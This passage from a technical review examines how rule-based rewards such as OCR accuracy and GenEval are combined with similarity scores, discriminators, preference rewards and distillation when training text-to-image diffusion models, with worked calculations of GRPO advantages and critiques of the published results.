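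A rule's most obvious weakness is that it is narrow, though the results with the KL penalty suggest that this is often manageable. SD3.5-M already produced reasonable images, and the penalty largely preserved their quality while training on the rule corrected the spelling or the count. This works less well if the starting model is poor. The models trained on OCR accuracy without guidance learned to spell, but their images stayed about as poor as before or got worse.

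A fixed rule also becomes less useful as the generator improves. If a generator succeeds 95% of the time on every prompt, all 24 images in a group succeed about 29% of the time ($0.95^{24} \approx 0.29$), and those groups teach it nothing. The remaining groups depend heavily on a few low scores. If 23 images have the same reward and one has any lower reward, the normalised advantages are

$$A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{23} \approx -4.80, \qquad A_{\text{others}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{23}} \approx +0.21 .$$

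If the OCR program or the detector gives a correct image a low score by mistake, the update strongly discourages that image. Such mistakes should make up a growing share of the low scores as real errors disappear. Further training may still raise the score, but the gain is more likely to come from adapting to the scorer than from better counting or spelling.

The most serious objection is that Flow-GRPO's evidence for success comes from the same scorer used in training, although the test prompts were new. If the model learned to exploit an error in the scorer, its test score would rise too. The gains on T2I-CompBench++ make it very unlikely that exploitation explains most of the GenEval result, especially for position, but they don't confirm the figure of 0.95. The Flow-GRPO paper has no similar check for OCR, because the text accuracy it reports is the training reward on new prompts. Scoring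 the images with a different OCR program would be an easy check, but that program might make some of the same mistakes, so people would also need to read a sample of the signs.

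## Adding other signals to a rule-based reward

A rule checks one ability, so developers often combine it with signals that cover more of the image. The extra signal can be a second reward, a discriminator, or a separately trained model. These signals have improved image quality in several experiments, but the result depends heavily on how developers weight them. None of them corrects the rule's own mistakes.

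### Similarity to a reference image

Adv-GRPO retrains PickScore during the run but leaves OCR accuracy and GenEval as they are. To protect image quality when training on these rules, Mao and colleagues add a score for resemblance to a reference image:

$$R = \lambda\, R_{\text{rule}}(x_g, c) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x_g, x_r).$$

Here $x_g$ is the generated image, $x_r$ is a reference image that Qwen-Image made for the same prompt $c$, and $\text{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the similarity between CLIP's representations of the two images. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

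The choice of $\lambda$ can reverse the order of two images. Suppose one image has "Fresh Bread" in correct letters on a blank wall, while another shows a realistic bakery whose sign reads "Fresh Braed". With made-up but plausible similarities, the rewards are:

| Image | OCR accuracy | CLIP similarity | $R$ at $\lambda = 0.8$ | $R$ at $\lambda = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, blank wall | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
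| Misspelled sign, realistic bakery | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The order changes at $\lambda \approx 0.56$. The training details in the paper don't include the value that Mao and colleagues used.

If all 16 signs in a group are correct, similarity alone determines the update, whether $\lambda$ is 0.4 or 0.99. The rule adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the mean removes it. The remaining differences all contain the factor $1-\lambda$, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The generator can therefore learn from groups that would provide no training signal under the OCR reward alone, but as its spelling improves, resemblance to Qwen-Image's pictures has more influence on training.

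This part of Adv-GRPO mixes two rewards and involves no adversarial training. The formula contains no discriminator, and the paper describes no updates to CLIP. The results still appear as Adv-GRPO in the paper's tables, so readers could easily mistake them for evidence that adversarial training works with a rule-based reward.

### The human study

The combined reward raised SD3's OCR accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91, the same accuracy Flow-GRPO reached with the OCR reward alone. Mao and colleagues showed pairs of images from two models to 12 expert evaluators, who chose the better one for aesthetics, agreement with the prompt and quality. The comparison used 100 prompts for each reward setting.

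The evaluators preferred the model with the combined reward to Flow-GRPO in 85.3% of the aesthetic comparisons. Against the original SD3, it won 77.6% of the prompt-agreement comparisons but did slightly worse on aesthetics. The similarity score therefore seems to have prevented much, but not all, of the aesthetic damage from the OCR reward.

The size of the study is unclear. The main text reports 12,000 judgments, which matches 12 people judging 100 prompts in each of 10 comparisons, but the supplement by Mao and colleagues describes three experts per question and 300 annotations. Some published percentages, such as 72.4%, can't come from 300 votes, since 217 votes give 72.3% and 218 give 72.7%. Even with 300 votes, the sampling error on 85.3% would be about two percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the result.

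A more serious problem is that the reference images come from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator than SD3. Flow-GRPO learned only from scores of SD3's own images, so the combined reward had better examples as well as a different formula. Mao and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning on good images reached an OCR accuracy of only 0.68, so better images alone don't explain the spelling. For aesthetics, however, they compared fine-tuning with a different version of their method, which uses DINO, so we don't know how much of the 85.3% comes from Qwen-Image's better pictures. A developer training the strongest available generator would also have no better model to take references from.

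The baseline may also have been weak. Mao and colleagues argue that a KL penalty limits learning, and their Flow-GRPO model with the penalty reached an OCR accuracy of only 0.80. Liu and colleagues reported 0.92 with the penalty, with little loss of image quality. The two groups used different base models, SD3 and SD3.5-M, but these started from almost the same accuracy. Mao and colleagues may have trained too briefly or set the penalty too high. The Flow-GRPO model in the human study also appears to have been trained without the penalty, since the paper lists the penalised version separately. The study therefore shows that a similarity score is better than no protection, but not that it is better than a well-chosen KL penalty.

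### Weights and scales

Mao and colleagues also trained Flow-GRPO on a mixture of PickScore and OCR accuracy. This model matched Adv-GRPO's OCR accuracy of 0.91, but its PickScore was 21.60, slightly below the original SD3's 21.70. They contrast this with Adv-GRPO's PickScore of 22.78, but Adv-GRPO's two scores come from separate models, one trained with the OCR reward and the other on PickScore alone. A single model trained on two rewards would have difficulty matching two specialised ones. It is still surprising that PickScore didn't rise at all when it was part of the reward. The OCR reward may have dominated the mixture.

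One reward can dominate another even if both have the same weight, because GRPO responds to differences within a group. If OCR accuracy varies by 0.4 between images and CLIP similarity by only 0.06, the OCR reward mostly determines the ranking. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, avoid this by normalising each reward separately before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \frac{R_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1 .$$

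Here $R_{k,i}$ is the $k$-th reward for image $i$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation within the group, and $w_k$ is its weight.

Separate normalisation can go too far in the other direction. Consider four bakery signs with equal weights on OCR accuracy and similarity:

| Text in the image | OCR accuracy | CLIP similarity | Advantage if rewards are added first | Advantage if each is normalised first |
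|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh Bread | 1.0 | 0.70 | +1.41 | +0.04 |
| Fersh Bread | 0.8 | 0.72 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Fresh Braed | 0.8 | 0.74 | +0.08 | +0.22 |
| Fersh Braed | 0.6 | 0.76 | −1.41 | −0.04 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them makes similarity almost irrelevant. Normalising each reward before adding them gives a misspelled sign the highest advantage, because a difference of 0.02 in similarity then counts for nearly two thirds as much as a misspelled word. Raising the weight on OCR accuracy to 0.7 gives the correct sign the highest advantage again, at +0.59. Normalising first therefore makes the weights easier to interpret, but developers still have to decide how much a misspelled word matters.

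### A discriminator on DINO features

Mao and colleagues also replaced the rule entirely with the adversarially trained discriminator built on DINO. Its whole-image score can respond to composition and content, while its patch scores can respond to texture and detail.

The discriminator's classification head learns from a hinge loss. If it gives a reference image the whole-image score $h_r$ and a generated image the score $h_g$, the loss is

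$$\max(0,\, 1 - h_r) + \max(0,\, 1 + h_g),$$

and the patches have a loss of the same form. If the head gives the reference image 1.3 and the generated image −0.4, the reference image adds nothing to the loss and the generated image adds 0.6. The head therefore stops learning from images that it already classifies correctly by a margin of at least 1.

On general prompts, evaluators preferred the resulting model to SD3 in 72.4% of aesthetic comparisons. They preferred its image quality to that of Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore in 93.5% of comparisons. The generator's DINO similarity to the reference images was as high with 200 references as with 1,000.

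The discriminator improved spelling and composition much less than a rule-based reward did. It raised OCR accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69, whereas the OCR reward had raised OCR accuracy to 0.91. Ordinary fine-tuning on good images reached an OCR accuracy of 0.68, so the discriminator added almost nothing to spelling. One wrong letter changes only a small part of a picture, and the discriminator's head can usually recognise an SD3 image in easier ways.

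*AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a discriminator as a reward, for generators with only two or four steps. The discriminator can score partly denoised images, so each step gets its own advantage. *AdvDMD* adds HPS and CLIPScore as rewards but no rule, and uses GenEval only to test the finished models. Four-step SD3.5-M scored 0.706 on GenEval with the discriminator alone and 0.707 with all three rewards, compared with 0.69 for the original 40-step model. This is a good result for a generator with a tenth of the steps, but it again suggests that a discriminator is a poor substitute for a reward that counts objects. DualHeads, described earlier, avoids the problem by training one head as a discriminator and the other to imitate the rule.

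### Adding preference rewards to GenEval

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) kept the rule-based reward and added preference rewards. Their method trains a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a partly denoised image. If the prediction rises after a denoising step, that step probably helped. Training can therefore credit individual steps, whereas GRPO gives every step in generating an image the same advantage.

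Liang and colleagues found that reward hacking was usually more severe with verifiable rewards than with preference rewards. A generator trained on GenEval alone often drew the requested objects correctly but simplified the background or left it out. With preference rewards, images converged on a few colours, styles and layouts. Training on GenEval and HPS together produced richer scenes and delayed reward hacking, but the generator could still come to rely on shortcuts after enough training. They therefore also recommend stopping training early.

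Liang and colleagues also conclude that a KL penalty only slows reward hacking, because runs with and without it showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards. This conflicts with the measurements by Liu and colleagues, where the penalty prevented most of the loss of image quality without lowering the GenEval score. Liang and colleagues' evidence is weaker because it consists of descriptions and example images. They also trained without classifier-free guidance, so both results may be right for their own settings.

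Their results, in the table below, show how much performance is lost by adding the extra rewards. The second row combines results from three separate models, each trained on the reward in that column. The last two rows are for models trained on CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval together, with equal weights. All the models in the table are versions of SD3.5-M without guidance.

| Training | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
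|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| Critic method, one reward per model | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.98 |
| Critic method, three rewards | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.92 |
| GRPO, three rewards | 0.280 | 0.339 | 0.77 |

Every score was lower with three rewards than with one. The critic method kept much more of the GenEval gain than GRPO did, but less of the HPSv2.1 gain. Liang and colleagues rank the methods by the sum of the three scores, which favours the critic method because GenEval varies over a much wider range than the other two. All runs lasted 300 iterations, so the lower scores may partly reflect slower learning.

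The critic has a separate output for each reward because the rewards have different scales. When all three shared one output, the GenEval score of the older model Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.50 to 0.42. Differences in scale therefore cause problems for a critic as well as for GRPO's advantages.

### Separate teachers

If several rewards interfere with each other, one can train a separate model on each and combine the models afterwards. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-OPD*, first measured the interference in SD3.5-M by adding rewards one after another:

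| Rewards used | GenEval | OCR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| GenEval and OCR | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus PickScore | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus DeQA | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The two rule-based rewards worked fairly well together. Adding OCR accuracy lowered the GenEval score by 5 points and raised the spelling score by 26. The rewards for appearance lowered GenEval more, which is consistent with the earlier finding that training on PickScore alone lowers it.

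Flow-OPD, short for on-policy distillation for flow matching, avoids adding the rewards together. It works as follows:

1. Flow-GRPO trains a specialised teacher for each task. Fang and colleagues use the released models for GenEval, OCR accuracy and PickScore, and train another on a mixture of DeQA and PickScore.
2. The student starts from a merger of the teachers' parameters. In another version, it starts from SD3.5-M and first learns from images that the teachers generated.
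3. The student generates images for a prompt. At every step, the teacher for that kind of prompt predicts a direction from the student's partly denoised image.
4. An update moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's.

"On-policy" means that the student model trains on images it generates itself. It therefore receives corrections in situations that result from its own mistakes and might never occur when a teacher generates the image. Each correction covers every value in the image's compressed representation, so it contains far more information than a single score for the finished image.

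To protect image quality, a frozen teacher for appearance also supplies a direction for every prompt. At each step, the total loss is

$$w(t)\,\big(\|v_\theta - v_{\text{task}}\|^2 + \kappa\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{aes}}\|^2\big),$$

where $v_\theta$, $v_{\text{task}}$ and $v_{\text{aes}}$ are the directions that the student, the task teacher and the appearance teacher predict, $w(t)$ depends on the noise level, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the protection. The best prediction for a single image and step is

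$$v_\theta = \frac{v_{\text{task}} + \kappa\, v_{\text{aes}}}{1+\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.25$, the combined direction lies a fifth of the way from the task teacher's direction to the appearance teacher's. The method still compromises between correctness and appearance, but it does so by combining two directions instead of two scores.

Fang and colleagues present the distillation loss as equivalent to a policy gradient whose reward is the negative divergence between student and teacher. But the gradient they give would average to 0, because the divergence at a given step doesn't depend on the random noise the sampler adds next, so it acts like a constant reward. This doesn't undermine the method, because the loss also makes sense as ordinary regression towards the teacher's prediction.

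The main comparison is with GRPO on GenEval, OCR accuracy and PickScore in the ratio 3:1:1:

| Model | GenEval | OCR accuracy | DeQA | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval teacher | 0.94 | 0.65 | 4.01 | 21.53 |
| OCR teacher | 0.64 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 21.69 |
| PickScore teacher | 0.51 | 0.69 | 4.22 | 23.19 |
| GRPO on the 3:1:1 mixture | 0.73 | 0.83 | 4.33 | 21.84 |
| The same, from merged teachers | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.18 | 21.87 |
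| Flow-OPD, from merged teachers | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.31 | 23.05 |

The distilled student is about as good as each specialist at its own task. (The abstract gives 92 for GenEval and 94 for OCR accuracy, slightly different from the table.) It gains 20 points on GenEval and 10 on OCR accuracy over the mixture. But merging the teachers gives GRPO a much better start, so it is fairer to measure distillation's contribution from that same start, where its advantage is 9 points on GenEval and 7 on OCR accuracy.

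On T2I-CompBench++, which provides a check with a different scorer, the distilled student scored 0.684 on the number of objects and 0.457 on three-dimensional position, compared with 0.639 and 0.368 for the mixture. The Flow-GRPO model trained only on GenEval scored 0.675 and 0.447, so the student seems to have kept that model's broader skills.

The evidence on appearance is less independent. DeQA and PickScore helped to train the appearance teacher, so high scores on them are unsurprising. The method also got higher scores from other networks, with a predicted aesthetic score of 6.23 compared with 5.93 for the mixture. Without the appearance teacher, that score was 5.89, so distilling the task teachers alone did not make the images more attractive.

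Distillation doesn't require the rewards, but someone has to train the teachers first. Fang and colleagues could download three of theirs, while a developer starting from scratch would need a full reinforcement learning run for each teacher. The student also learns to reproduce whatever its teachers do. If the OCR teacher gained reward by drawing oversized letters, the distillation loss trains the student to draw them too.

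### Rewards in a production system

Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, from Alibaba, is the successor to the model that supplied the reference images for Adv-GRPO. For text-to-image generation, Xu and colleagues describe three rewards, for agreement with the prompt, aesthetics and portraits, and mention neither OCR accuracy nor GenEval among them. Each reward comes from a vision-language model that the developers fine-tuned on human ratings. The model assigns a probability to every score from 1 to 5, and the reward is the expected score:

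$$R = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s\; p(s \mid x, c).$$

If the model gives the scores 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the reward is 4.2. The reward can therefore reflect small differences between images that would both get a 4 if the model output only its most likely score.

The reward still covers the abilities that GenEval checks. The instructions for judging agreement with the prompt rank the presence and number of objects first, then attributes such as colour, then spatial relations, then actions. An image that fails the most important criteria gets a low score however good the rest is. This resembles a rule, but a trained model makes the judgement and needs no list of required objects. That is probably a large advantage for a commercial system, whose users write prompts that GenEval's templates don't cover.

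Xu and colleagues vary the reward weights by type of prompt. They give the portrait reward more weight for portraits, and the reward for matching the prompt more weight for prompts with lettering. Before training, they also discard prompts for which the original model's images all score about the same, because the model can learn little from them.

Reward hacking continued even when learned judges replaced rules. When Xu and colleagues trained on all 40 denoising steps, the images deteriorated within a few iterations. They now train on a subset, mainly the noisy early steps that determine the layout.

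Xu and colleagues also use distillation from teachers, but they divide the work differently from Fang and colleagues. They train one teacher on text-to-image generation with all three rewards together and another on image editing, then distill both into a student. They report that this works better than reinforcement learning on both tasks at once, but they support the comparison only with example images.

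The finished model improved on the original in a public arena, where users vote between images from anonymous models. Its Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193 for text-to-image generation and from 1256 to 1349 for editing. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 61% of direct comparisons with the original for generation and 63% for editing. On the company's own benchmark, the overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84. Prompt agreement and aesthetics, which the rewards target most directly, improved by only about 1.6 points each, while creative generation improved by 6.7. These results don't separate the effect of the rewards from that of distillation.

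*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) also describes rewards built from human preference data, and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) combines Flow-GRPO with rewards for aesthetics and agreement with the prompt. But some large systems still use rules, as Mage-Flow does in its reward.

### Choosing between the options

The options differ in what they protect, what they cost and what a generator can still exploit:

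| Addition or alternative | What it protects | Main cost | What remains exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The original model's appearance and variety | Longer training | Errors in the rule that need only small changes to the model |
| Similarity to a reference image | Content and style close to the reference | A good image for each prompt, and a weight to tune | Faults that CLIP barely registers |
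| Preference reward | Attractiveness | Human choices to train it, and often a lower rule score | The preference network's taste for certain colours and styles |
| Discriminator without a rule | Overall resemblance to the reference images | Reference images, and a second network to train | Wrong letters and counts, and superficial traces of the reference generator |
| Separate teachers | Each skill from interference by the others | A training run for every teacher | Any exploit that a teacher has learned |
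| Learned judges instead of a rule | Agreement with unrestricted prompts, and appearance | Human ratings, and a large model to score every image | The judges' mistakes, which are hard to check |

No experiment compares all of these methods on the same generator, so the choice depends partly on what a developer has available. A KL penalty is the natural starting point because it needs no new data, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments it preserved most of the image quality. If the original model's images aren't good enough, staying close to them helps little, and reference images or a preference reward are more useful. Separate teachers make most sense when specialised models already exist or when one model has to do several tasks.

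A reward added to a rule must penalise the fault that the rule misses. TextPecker's composite reward does this for malformed letters because one of its two parts counts them. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector in their experiments, but neither reward reliably penalised malformed bodies.
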